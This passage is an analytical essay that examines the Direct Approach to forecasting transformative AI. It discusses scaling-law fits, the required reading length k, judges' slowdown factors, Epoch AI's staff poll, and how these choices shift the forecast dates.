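These problems have had little effect on the everyday use of scaling laws, which is to decide how large a model to train on how much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) found that the original paper's model sizes were ambiguous, with discrepancies of up to 15%, but that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter held under all three interpretations of those sizes. Mistakes in dividing compute between model size and text also waste little of it, because the loss barely changes near the best division. *Problems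 with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) examined a popular shortcut that fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute. Applied to Meta's data for Llama 3, the shortcut overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%, but this error would waste only 6.5% of the training budget.

The Direct Approach lacks this protection because it needs E and the absolute size of the exponents. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the fit by deliberately adding up to 40 million parameters to every model's count, or subtracting as many, which is a large change for the smallest models and a negligible one for the largest. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. If β stays near the refit's value, the elasticity then ranges from about 4.8 to 7.8. Those are extreme errors, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. But researchers disagree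 about whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and this choice has the same kind of effect.

### Is the formula itself right?

The argument so far assumes that the formula has the right shape and that only its constants are uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relation between compute and the best achievable loss curved slightly as models grew, so small and large models gave different projections. They left the curvature for later work. If it continues, no single elasticity will apply at all scales.

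In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that the size and data penalties add up. In their measurements, increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They instead raise the sum of the two penalties to a power before adding E. The best split still satisfies the same condition, so the elasticity becomes (1/α + 1/β) divided by that power, with all the constants refitted.

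Videau and colleagues tested both formulas on held-out runs with larger models and more data than the runs used for fitting. On one collection, the original formula missed the loss by 2.5% on average and theirs by 2.3%. On the other, where the held-out runs used about ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, the errors were 5.2% and 0.7%. A paper-length threshold at a slowdown of 50 allows a KL divergence of less than 1% of the total loss. An error of 2.5% in the predicted loss is about three times that limit, and even an error of 0.7% is most of it.

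### The slowdown factor and the judge's confidence

Required compute depends on k and the slowdown factor only through their ratio. A threshold of 5,600 tokens for a judge 50 times slower than ideal requires the same compute as 1,120 tokens for a judge 10 times slower, or 112 tokens for the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu's chart shows this as parallel lines for slowdowns of 2, 10, 50 and 250. With the rounded constants, each line is about 4.6 orders of magnitude of compute from the next. Measuring the slowdown factor therefore matters as much as choosing k well. Replacing an ordinary reader with a specialist who is five times quicker raises the required compute by about 4.6 orders of magnitude, even if k stays the same.

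The uncertainties in the two quantities also combine. If k could be wrong by a factor of 10 and the slowdown by a factor of 5, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 50, which is 11 orders of magnitude of compute. It is unlikely that both errors are that large and push the ratio in the same direction. If the errors are independent and are combined as standard deviations, the total is about 8 orders of magnitude, or 7 with the refit. In Epoch AI's staff poll, which a later section covers, the uncertainty in each quantity was larger than these factors.

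The judge's confidence level also matters more for compute than for reading length. A judge who wants to be 99% sure needs 2.56 times as much text as one who stops at 90%. If the required k stays at 5,600 tokens, switching to the 99% judge lowers the compute requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, or 2.3 with the refit. The requirement falls because the 99% judge needs more evidence before deciding, so a model's text can contain more evidence per token and still last 5,600 tokens. Two forecasts that both require 5,600 tokens can therefore differ in compute by a factor of several hundred if one assumes a 90% judge and the other a 99% judge.

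The required compute rises if the model must be harder to recognise within a document of fixed length. As the previous section explained, limiting a judge to 60% accuracy when they must guess at the end of a paper requires a k-performance of about 14 times the paper's length. With the rounded constants, that adds more than seven orders of magnitude to the compute in the middle row of the tables.

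### A ceiling on k-performance

The calculations above assume that E is the true entropy of text. As the previous section noted, k-performance has a ceiling if the best loss a type of model can reach stays some distance δ above that entropy. At 90% confidence,

highest possible k ≈ 1.76 · s / δ

With a slowdown of 50 and δ = 0.03 nats, the maximum is about 2,900 tokens, so no amount of compute would bring that type of model to the length of a scientific paper. The figure of 0.03 is the refit's standard error on E, which measures how precisely the runs determine the level at which the models' loss flattens out. It is a useful yardstick for δ because researchers who know that level only to within about 0.03 nats cannot detect a gap of that size. It is not an estimate of δ, because the runs provide no information about how far the level lies above the entropy of text.

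A permanent gap can greatly increase the compute requirement even when it is too small to rule out paper length. The paper-length threshold allows a total KL divergence of 0.0157 nats, and any permanent gap uses up part of that allowance. With the refit's constants, a gap of 0.005 nats multiplies the compute requirement by about 9, a gap of 0.010 by about 300, and a gap of 0.015 by about 40 million. The requirement also becomes more sensitive to k near the ceiling. Raising the required k by a tenth multiplies the compute by 1.7 with no gap and by 5 with a gap of 0.010 nats.

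There is some reason to expect a gap. In the appendix that derives their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues define the ideal predictor as one that sees the preceding text only up to a maximum length, so E is the entropy of the next token given that limited context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that in many kinds of English text, the next character keeps getting easier to predict as the model sees more context, out to at least 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,200 tokens. That is well within the length of a paper. An ideal judge reading the whole paper could use patterns across those distances that a model with a shorter context would fail to reproduce.

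Developers can reduce this part of the gap by giving models more context. The ceiling applies only to a particular type of model, and it rises with the slowdown factor, which may grow as models improve. At a slowdown of 250, the same gap of 0.03 nats would allow about 14,600 tokens, enough for most papers.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the exact entropy of text, so the Direct Approach gives no weight to the possibility that paper length is unreachable at any scale. If it were unreachable, the upper bound on compute would be infinite and so useless for forecasting.

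## Why it is hard to set a threshold for scientific writing

In chess, a required k of 250 moves has a clear meaning because nearly all games end sooner. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested gaining experience with k on games by calculating the method's upper bound for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing it with the compute developers needed to master each game. Such tests could show whether the bound holds, but they would not give a value of k for research, which has no clear endpoint. A project may end in a two-page note or run through decades of papers that build on one another.

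Barnett's post introducing the Direct Approach, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), defines the target length as the one over which "we expect the most complex reasoning to emerge". For science, he used roughly the length of an average paper, which the next section converts to about 5,600 tokens. Readers objected to that choice for several reasons, and Barnett conceded much of the criticism.

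### Does text have a natural length?

Measurements have found no distance beyond which words in English stop depending on earlier words. If that dependence ended after about 500 tokens, a forecaster could reasonably set the required k there, since any longer text would be a string of unrelated pieces.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, showed language models more and more of the preceding text and measured how much each extension helped them predict the next words. He subtracted the help the models got from the same words in scrambled order, which left the effect of the words' arrangement. In ten collections of text from six language families, this effect fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, out to about 1,000 tokens. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens back holds ten times as many tokens as the stretch from 10 to 100, each with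 about a tenth of the influence, so the two stretches matter about equally. When the effect is measured in nats, it falls somewhat more steeply, and each tenfold stretch contributes about two thirds as much as the one before.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, estimated how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second. In Wikipedia and in books published before 1919, this amount grew as a power of the passage's length across thousands of tokens. The kind of text also matters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports steady gains from longer contexts for web pages and Wikipedia articles, but the gains seemed to level off in poetry.

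However, long-range dependence doesn't have to come from long chains of reasoning. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models the slow gain at long range as growing certainty about a text's "effective grammar", the particular rules it follows. A model can estimate an author's habits better from ten pages than from one, even if the tenth page doesn't depend logically on the first. Barenholtz's subtraction removes the influence of topic and vocabulary, but it would leave the influence of habits of sentence structure. These measurements therefore rule out a short natural limit, but they don't show how long a piece of scientific reasoning is.

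### Short papers that took long thought

One commenter on Barnett's post imagined a model trained to produce equations that describe reality. The equations would be short, but finding them would require keeping many things in mind for a long time. Scientific papers similarly leave out most of the reading, failed attempts and calculations behind them.

Barnett's general answer to his critics was that he wanted to predict when models could reason reliably, at a human level, over long sequences. That answer strengthens this objection. If k stands for the length of the reasoning, it should cover the notes and false starts as well as the finished paper, because a model that reasons in writing has to keep all of it coherent. If the working makes the whole text ten times as long as the paper, the required k rises from 5,600 tokens to 56,000. Under the refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues,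 that multiplies the compute by about 400,000.

Paper length can be partly defended as a threshold, because a model that writes a correct paper straight off, with no working, has done something harder than the scientist did. Another commenter estimated that people need six or seven orders of magnitude more time than a model to create a paper, and called such a model "ridiculously overpowered". But this defence requires a judge who notices wrong results. The ideal judge knows how likely a scientist is to write each equation, so a wrong one counts against the model immediately, but a human reader may need weeks to check an equation that takes seconds to read. The objection therefore raises the required k, though nobody has measured how much working a typical paper leaves out.

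### A few decisive steps

KL divergence is an average over tokens, and most tokens in a paper are easy to predict. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose points in reports, meeting transcripts, book chapters and other documents where a language model predicted the next token correctly and confidently. They cut the context to the last 32 tokens, then lengthened it in stages until the model made the correct prediction again. In 75% to 80% of cases, it needed no more than the last 96 tokens. They warn that average loss can therefore hide progress, or the lack of it, on long-range reasoning. Because they left out every token the model got wrong, the share needing longer context may be higher among difficult tokens.

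A paper's value may depend on very few of its tokens. Suppose a paper contains ten decisive steps, and a good scientist gets each one right 90% of the time. A model gets each right half the time but otherwise writes exactly as the scientist does. If each step is a choice between right and wrong, it adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 3.7 nats over the paper. A required k of 5,600 tokens with a slowdown factor of 50 allows 88 nats over the same paper. The model easily meets this threshold, although it gets all ten steps right in about one paper in a thousand, compared with about one in three for the scientist.

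To exclude this model by length alone, the forecaster would have to raise the required k to about 134,000 tokens, which takes about 50 million times as much compute with the refitted constants. The ideal judge would recognise the model after about five of the ten steps, or halfway through one paper. Much of the problem therefore comes from using a single slowdown factor for every kind of flaw. A referee who skims the prose and checks the proof may be close to ideal at finding errors of reasoning. If so, it would be better to measure the slowdown on those errors than to raise k.

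Barnett largely accepts the worry that loss may reveal little about a model's abilities. He lists it among the weaknesses of his approach in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, and says that forecasters may eventually need benchmark results instead.

### Papers that go beyond earlier papers

The commenter who raised the speed of writing also argued that important new papers go beyond the existing distribution of papers, so the formula may measure only "the ability to coherently rehash stuff that is already known". Barnett called this a good point, but replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably, rather than how hard it is to copy a distribution. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could already write original poems, which suggested to him that language models learn the skills behind human writing.

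Important papers seem to be harder for language models to predict. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than two million papers using five models whose training had ended before the papers appeared. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs and award-winning conference papers were less predictable than others. But the most surprising papers were overrepresented among both the most discounted and the most celebrated work. These results also don't show how far the models fall short of a perfect predictor, since that predictor might also assign a real discovery low probability. In the Direct Approach's terms, the extra loss is part entropy and part KL divergence, and the scores don't separate them.

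Barnett's reply answers the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read, and the record of existing AI systems, covered in a later section, supports him. But his reply doesn't show that k-performance measures the ability to make discoveries. Suppose one human paper in a thousand is a breakthrough, and a model writes perfect ordinary papers but produces breakthroughs at a tenth of the human rate. The difference adds about 0.0014 nats of KL divergence per paper. Even the ideal judge would have to read about 1,250 papers to be 90% confident whether humans or the model wrote them.

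No practical value of k would exclude that model. This hardly matters to a forecaster who expects transformation to come from enormous amounts of competent, routine research. But a forecaster who thinks transformation depends on rare breakthroughs needs a different kind of threshold than k.

### Experiments

In most sciences, researchers also have to observe the world. Barnett's post simplifies research to writing high-quality papers, because papers "genuinely judged to be high quality and not fraudulent" presumably result from sound research. But it is hard to judge from the text alone whether a paper meets that standard.

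Suppose a chemist measures a melting point, and the earlier text of the paper leaves 20 values equally likely. A perfect model of the text gives each value a probability of one in twenty and writes one of them down. Its KL divergence at that point is zero, even though the result it writes is made up. Lower loss on text can't fix this, because the earlier text doesn't contain the answer. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to use tools, so a judge could repeat the measurement, but a scaling law fitted to text doesn't predict how often a model would pass such a check.

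The commenter who pressed this point speculated that some of the "irreducible" loss might become reducible once a model could observe the world. That is true in the chemist's case, since a model that could read the thermometer could put all its probability on the right value. Barnett agreed that science takes much more than thinking well. He said that his method is meant to predict reliable reasoning, and that he had not defended the further assumption that good AI reasoners would lead to transformative AI, an assumption he found questionable himself.

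This reply mostly concedes the objection, and it narrows what the method can forecast. No value of k is enough for laboratory science, but the objection has little force for mathematics and much of theoretical computer science, because a complete paper in those fields contains what a sufficiently patient judge needs to check it.

### Scientific text and internet text

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models largely on internet text. Several commenters doubted that scientific papers would have the same irreducible loss or the same exponents. Barnett agreed, said he had no scaling law for a better collection of text, and hoped someone would replace the scaling law he used.

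Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) have since supplied some of the missing data in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 88 models on each of six collections and fitted the same formula to each collection. The table gives their constants for three of the collections, along with new calculations of the compute needed at 90% confidence for a required k of 5,600 tokens and a slowdown of 50.

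| Collection | E | α | β | Elasticity | FLOP for k = 5,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 4.7 | 6 × 10^26 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics and science) | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 1 × 10^25 |
| StarCoder (computer code) | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 4.1 | 5 × 10^24 |

On these figures, mathematical and scientific text needs about 50 times less compute than web text. The gap is about 30-fold under an alternative formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prefer. So the commenters were right that the kind of text matters, and here it makes the task easier. It changes how much compute a given k requires but does not affect the choice of k.

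The absolute figures are not very reliable. The largest run behind the fits used about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and the models processed at most 512 tokens at a time, less than a tenth of a paper. Even for web text, the result is several hundred times lower than the one from the refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. That gap is larger than the gap between the results for web pages and scientific writing.

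Developers also train models on a mixture of texts, while the judge reads only papers. One commenter pointed out that AI companies had probably already used all the scientific papers they could find. If so, training on more text of other kinds might keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a model trained on one collection can level off well above the best achievable loss on another. In the Direct Approach, this permanent gap caps k-performance.

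Barnett (2024) measured such gaps himself in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*. He took versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 15 stages of its training and trained each further on small samples of other texts. He then estimated the extra loss that would remain no matter how long the original training lasted. Before the further training reduced it, this gap was 0.166 nats for recent mathematics papers and 1.305 nats for a statistics textbook. With the largest sample of mathematics papers, his formula gives a remaining gap of about 0.11 nats. At a slowdown of 50, this gap would limit the k-performance to about 800 tokens.

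The cap is only illustrative, because Barnett's 95% interval for the mathematics gap extends to zero. He also kept the model's size fixed and thought that larger models might well have smaller gaps.

### Average papers and excellent ones

In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett complains that definitions of human-level AI often leave unclear whether a system must surpass the median human, the top tenth or everyone. The required k is ambiguous in the same way. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of published papers would write weak and strong papers in the same proportions as scientists do.

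A forecaster might instead require papers as good as the best 1%. The model would then have to match a different distribution, which the existing scaling laws don't cover. This standard also shows how lenient a k of one paper's length can be. If a model writes exactly like the average scientist, its KL divergence from the top 1% of papers is ln 100, or 4.6 nats per paper. With a slowdown of 50, that k allows 88 nats, so the model would pass as a top-1% scientist. The method could tell the two apart at that slowdown only if k were at least about 107,000 tokens, or 19 papers.

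Experts disagree about quality, but it's hard to believe they need 19 papers to tell average work from the very best. A slowdown of 50 seems too large for a judge assessing merit, as with the decisive steps.

The standard could also be a career's worth of papers. A hundred papers come to about 560,000 tokens, and with the refitted constants they require about 11 orders of magnitude more compute than one paper. That standard seems excessive unless a single model has to keep a whole research programme coherent. Scientists routinely continue work that others began, and a model could also start from published papers.

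### Reasons for a lower threshold

The required k might be lower for two reasons. First, researchers can divide a project into parts, and a model might write and check one part at a time while keeping a summary of the rest. It would then need to be reliable only over the length of a part, plus whatever the summary left out. Second, a model could do useful science even if a judge could immediately tell its writing from a human's. One critic observed that a system with excellent command of laboratory tools might be a better scientist than most people even if it could only summarise its findings and attach the data.

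Sempere therefore describes the Direct Approach's result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, not a forecast of when models will become transformative. Barnett warned that the bound might be so far above the real requirement that the method would be "fairly useless".

A forecaster can raise k to allow for hidden working, decisive steps and a higher standard of quality, but each of the examples above multiplies k by 10 to 24 and the compute by 400,000 or more. Dividing up the work could lower k by a similar factor. Nobody has measured any of these adjustments, so the length of a paper is better understood as a convention than as an estimate of what research requires. The convention suits theoretical work best, because no value of k can replace an experiment or guarantee a breakthrough.

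## Rules of thumb for the threshold, and how forecast dates move with them

The Direct Approach needs a value for the required k to produce a date. Barnett, Besiroglu and their colleagues at Epoch AI arrived at values by taking the length of a typical paper, which may be only a convention, by judging how long an existing model could stay coherent, and by polling the organisation's staff. The resulting compute estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, which can move the forecast date by decades.

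### The length of an average paper

Epoch AI gets its paper length from Fire and Guestrin's analysis of 120 million scientific papers, which found an average of 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token, that is 4,200 words, or 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI misprints the ratio as "0.75 tokens/word", which would give 3,150 tokens. With the elasticity of 6.5 from the original scaling law, using this ratio would underestimate the compute about 40-fold.

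Barnett's range for an average paper was 3,000 to 10,000 words, or about 4,000 to 13,300 tokens. The compute estimates for the two ends differ by a factor of 2,500, or about 860 with the refitted scaling law.

It is also unclear whether the judge should see only one paper. Sempere describes a model good enough for science as one that takes "multiple papers" to distinguish from a talented scientist. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, uses the example of a judge who needs 1,000 pages to tell the difference, when most papers are under 100. A thousand pages is about 670,000 tokens, 120 times Epoch AI's paper length, and using that length multiplies the required compute by more than 10^13. Convergence Analysis offered this as an example of a clear pass, not as a proposed threshold, but it shows how widely interpretations of "indistinguishable over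 a paper" can vary.

### Judging how long Chinchilla stays coherent

Barnett also suggested estimating the slowdown factor from an existing model, by asking over what length of text Chinchilla can reason coherently about 90% of the time. If the answer is a tweet but not a short blog post, the factor is between 10 and 50, because those values give Chinchilla a k-performance of about 71 and 356 tokens, respectively. The forecaster then follows the line for that slowdown on Barnett and Besiroglu's chart until it reaches the length of a scientific paper.

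The slowdown factor cancels out of this calculation. What remains is the ratio of the target length to the length Chinchilla can manage:

required compute ≈ Chinchilla's compute × (required k / Chinchilla's coherent length)^6.5

For a paper of 5,600 tokens, a coherent length of 356 tokens gives about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and one of 71 tokens gives about 10^36 FLOP. Barnett used reasoning of this kind to reach a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he took about 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound.

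This shortcut replaces an unfamiliar quantity with one that people can judge by reading a model's output, but it also changes what the forecaster is measuring. In the Direct Approach, 90% is the confidence of a judge deciding who wrote the text, whereas here it is how often the model's reasoning holds together. A model can write sensibly for pages and still be recognisable from its style after a paragraph, in which case its coherent length overstates its k-performance. A reader can also miss that a fluent passage makes no sense, and so overestimate the model's coherent length. Because the estimate depends on the ratio of two lengths, a fivefold disagreement about Chinchilla's coherent length changes the result by 4.6 orders of magnitude.

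One reader of Barnett's post tried the exercise with ChatGPT, using GPT-3's training compute. ChatGPT seemed to this reader able to write tweets easily and short blog posts barely, but not research papers, which suggested a slowdown of 25 to 75. Entering that range in Barnett's notebook moved the median date only from about 2041 to 2042. The range's geometric mean is about 43, close to the staff poll's median of 53, but both estimates were guesses made without timing a judge.

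### The staff poll

For their 2023 report, Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch staff to estimate the required k and the slowdown factor, and fitted a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to each. The 15th and 85th percentiles were 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for k, and 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown factor. Epoch AI's interactive model gives k an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. This is almost certainly the same estimate reported at wider percentiles, since a lognormal curve through the 2023 report's percentiles for k has its 10th and 90th percentiles at 1,990 and 222,500.

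The curve's median is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. Epoch AI says it anchored the distribution to the length of a typical scientific manuscript, yet the distribution gives about a 76% chance that the right threshold is longer. With the original constants, the poll's median k requires about 5,500 times as much compute as the paper-length heuristic.

The next table shows how much each polled range contributes to the spread in compute. It uses the 80% intervals and holds the scaling law fixed. The last row assumes that errors in k and in the slowdown are independent.

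| Quantity | 80% interval | Ratio of ends | Spread in compute, original law | Spread in compute, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required k | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | 111 | 13.3 orders of magnitude | 11.5 |
| Slowdown factor | 6.6 to 433 | 66 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| k divided by slowdown | 17 to 9,200 tokens | 545 | 17.8 | 15.4 |

The required k accounts for 56% of the combined variance, slightly more than the slowdown factor. With the original constants, the median requirement is about 10^35 FLOP and the 80% interval runs from about 10^26 to 10^44. The refit lowers the median to about 2 × 10^32. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise the Bio Anchors report for a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own distribution is hardly more informative with these inputs. It also fits poorly with Barnett's hard upper bound, since the polled values leave about a 24% chance that the requirement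 exceeds 10^40 FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu combined the answers using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, "depending on whichever we thought was more appropriate". If one person says 2,000 tokens and another says 200,000, the arithmetic mean is 101,000 and the geometric mean is 20,000. With the original constants, switching between these two means changes the estimated compute by 4.6 orders of magnitude.

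Sempere had no objection to the estimates, though he said he had not had time to examine them carefully. He thought it would be fairly easy to commission forecasts from others. More forecasters would help if they had different information. The staff shared an anchor and a workplace, so their average is closer to one informed guess than to several independent ones.

### Ruling out thresholds that are too low

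The polled distribution gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. An early version of Barnett's notebook gave about a 12% chance that transformative AI had already arrived, slightly more than the chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. This clearly needed correcting, though Barnett did not find it alarming in a distribution built without looking at the historical record.

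The simplest correction is to delete the probability below the largest training run, about 10^25 FLOP at the time, and scale up the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu rejected this because it makes the probability jump from zero to a substantial value at 10^25. If a run of 10^25 FLOP didn't come close to producing transformative AI, a run of 2 × 10^25 probably wouldn't either.

They instead treat arrival as a matter of chance, with a yearly rate that rises as a power of compute. In the interactive model the power is 0.3. If the requirement is T, a year of training runs at T brings an average of one arrival, and a year at a smaller amount C brings (C/T)^0.3. Epoch AI then enters a simplified history without transformative AI: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The probability of that history, given T, is

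exp(−[8 · (10^17/T)^0.3 + 2 · (10^23/T)^0.3 + (10^25/T)^0.3])

Bayes' rule multiplies the original weight on each possible requirement by this share, and the program then rescales the weights to sum to one. The share is 0.2% for a requirement of 10^23 FLOP, 22% for 10^25, 68% for 10^27 and 95% for 10^30.

This is the only step in which the historical record affects the choice of threshold, and it affects only the low end. At a slowdown of 50, with the original constants, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a k of about 570 tokens, or a page, so the update counts heavily against a page-length threshold. A forecaster cannot use it to choose between thresholds of one paper and ten papers, because both requirements keep nearly all their weight. Adding a year at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not change this conclusion much. Leaving aside better algorithms, it would cut the share of weight kept by a requirement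 of 10^27 FLOP from 68% to 30%, but the share kept by one of 10^30 FLOP only from 95% to 86%.

### Turning the bound into an estimate

Epoch AI's other adjustment is the five-sevenths rescaling toward 10^25 FLOP, which allows for the compute figure being an upper bound. It lowers the polled median from 10^35 to about 10^32.2 FLOP. Dividing the required k by 2.8 would have the same effect, so accepting the rescaling amounts to accepting a lower threshold.

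The rescaling also makes the forecast less sensitive to k. A tenfold increase in k raises the requirement by 4.65 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. Part of the model's apparent stability therefore comes from the number used for the rescaling, which is no better supported than k.

### Changing the threshold and watching the date

Convergence Analysis varied the polled inputs in the interactive model and recorded the median arrival date, which was 2033 with the default settings. Because required compute depends only on the ratio of k to the slowdown factor, the runs can be compared on one scale. The middle columns are new calculations from the original constants and the midpoint of each range.

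| Run | Increase in k / slowdown | Increase in compute after rescaling | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | none | none | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100 | 2.4-fold | 1.8 orders of magnitude | 2039 |
| k ten times higher | 10-fold | 4.65 | 2057 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 17-fold | 5.7 | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis describes the tenfold increase as a move from one paper to ten. Given the poll's median, it is closer to a move from four papers to 38.

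Each further order of magnitude of compute takes longer to reach, because the model caps both spending and algorithmic progress. Raising k tenfold adds 4.65 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement and 24 years to the forecast. That is about 0.2 orders a year, whereas training compute has recently grown by 0.7 orders a year before counting better algorithms. Spending on one training run cannot exceed a share of gross world product, with a midpoint of about 0.14%, or $165 billion. That is 3.4 orders of magnitude above the 2023 figure of $61 million. Algorithmic progress is capped at a median of about 5.2 orders. Starting from 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the two together reach about 10^34. That is enough for the default requirement of 10^32.2, but the tenfold increase in k requires about 10^36.8, and the remainder has to come from cheaper hardware and slow economic growth.

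The narrow slowdown range also removes most of the simulations in which judges are very slow and the requirement is very low, so fewer early arrivals remain to pull the median earlier.

Changes in the other direction moved the median much less. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could obtain was 2025, because the model includes an update that discounts requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, and a forecast that starts in 2023 has little room to move earlier than 2033. Users could switch off this update, but Convergence Analysis did not examine the results without it. The smaller shift mostly reflects the 2023 start date and is not evidence that the forecast is robust to a lower threshold.

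The number of years also depends on how the rest of the forecast works. A reader of Barnett's post entered its central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP into Tom Davidson's takeoff model, in which AI speeds up its own development. The resulting dates ran from 2029 to 2044, a span of 15 years. When the reader doubled a parameter for how much research effort improves software, the same range gave dates from 2027 to 2033, a span of six years. Epoch AI cautions that extrapolative models like its own can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

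### Why the published medians differ

Forecasts from the Direct Approach have carried several medians, and changes to the threshold explain few of the differences.

| Version | Median | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive model, August 2023 | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Interactive model, as Convergence Analysis reported it in May 2024 | 2033 | not given | 79% |
| Notebook, original scaling law | 2054 | 43% | 83% |
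| Notebook, refitted scaling law | 2044 | 62% | 89% |
| Epoch AI's current page | 2029 | 85% | 91% |

The August 2023 figures come from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. They are averages of five runs, because the program draws new random inputs each time. Since results vary between runs, a shift of a year or two may not mean much.

According to Epoch AI's change log, in July 2023 the organisation replaced its staff's estimate of algorithmic progress with one based on computer vision, and added an adjustment for the compute figure being an upper bound. In August it fixed a bug that produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations. In October it raised its estimate of algorithmic progress, and raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. In January 2024 it stopped presenting the dates as though transformative AI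 were certain to arrive this century, and in March it switched off the interactive controls.

No log entry records a new value for k or the slowdown factor. The log has no entry after March 2024, so it does not directly explain why Convergence Analysis reported 2033 two months later while the page now gives 2029. Convergence Analysis may have used settings from before October 2023. The faster growth introduced that month is the only logged change that would clearly bring the date forward. Rebuilding the model from its technical appendix may not settle this, because the appendix still lists the older, slower growth figures.

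In the notebook, which is a separate implementation, replacing the original scaling law with the refit moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Convergence Analysis suspects that the notebook uses different estimates of k and the slowdown, and generates the compute distribution differently, so it warns against treating 2044 as an updated forecast. The ten-year shift still indicates how much the scaling law matters. The notebook and the interactive model give dates 21 years apart even when both use the original law, so forecasts also depend heavily on other choices that aren't visible from the headline date.

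### Sensitivity is not evidence for a value

Changing the figures for spending and algorithmic progress can move the median by about as much as raising k tenfold, which moves it 24 years. Hadshar left the threshold alone and replaced Epoch AI's figures for both with those from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament of 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' figures (29 years) and to 2052 with the experts' (16 years).

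But there is now evidence on the growth inputs. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%, while Epoch AI now reports training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. There is no comparable evidence on whether 5,600, 21,000 or 210,000 tokens is the right threshold, and rerunning the forecast with another guess doesn't provide any. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed building up experience with k on games and measuring the slowdown by timing readers.

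The tournament also shows that people's forecasts can differ widely from those of a model that uses their own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Both groups may have thought that the task needs far more compute, or they may have doubted that compute is the deciding factor, and the model runs cannot distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI also says that the model's outputs are not its authors' overall views. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's own median date for economic growth above 5% a year was about 2035 to 2040.

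Convergence Analysis found it noteworthy that the Direct Approach and Bio Anchors have medians only about two decades apart despite starting from such different assumptions. When a reader questioned its use of "just" to describe the gap, Convergence Analysis replied that plausible changes to k or the slowdown moved the Direct Approach's forecast by a similar amount. This sensitivity is a fair reason not to see the two forecasts as contradictory, but it is an equally good reason not to count their rough agreement as support for either, because a slightly different answer to the staff poll could have produced agreement with a forecast for the 2030s or the 2070s.

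## Experiments on how quickly readers recognise machine text

Epoch's staff guessed at the slowdown factor, but an experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu describe in an appendix could measure it. Volunteers would read a text by either a person or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and stop once they were 90% sure which had written it. They would earn rewards for stopping early and for being well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of their verdicts were right. Comparing their average reading length with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor, and repeating the test with models of known KL divergence would show whether the factor is constant.

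No published study appears to have done all of this. In the two closest, readers saw the text in stages, but neither study measured the KL divergence or required readers to stop once they reached a set confidence.

### Text revealed in stages

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed readers the first 16 tokens of a passage and asked whether a person or a machine had written it. They repeated the question as they lengthened the passage in steps to 192 tokens. Half of the 300 passages came from web pages and half from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Paid crowd workers were right about half the time, even at full length. University students who had first worked through ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them were right at least 85% of the time.

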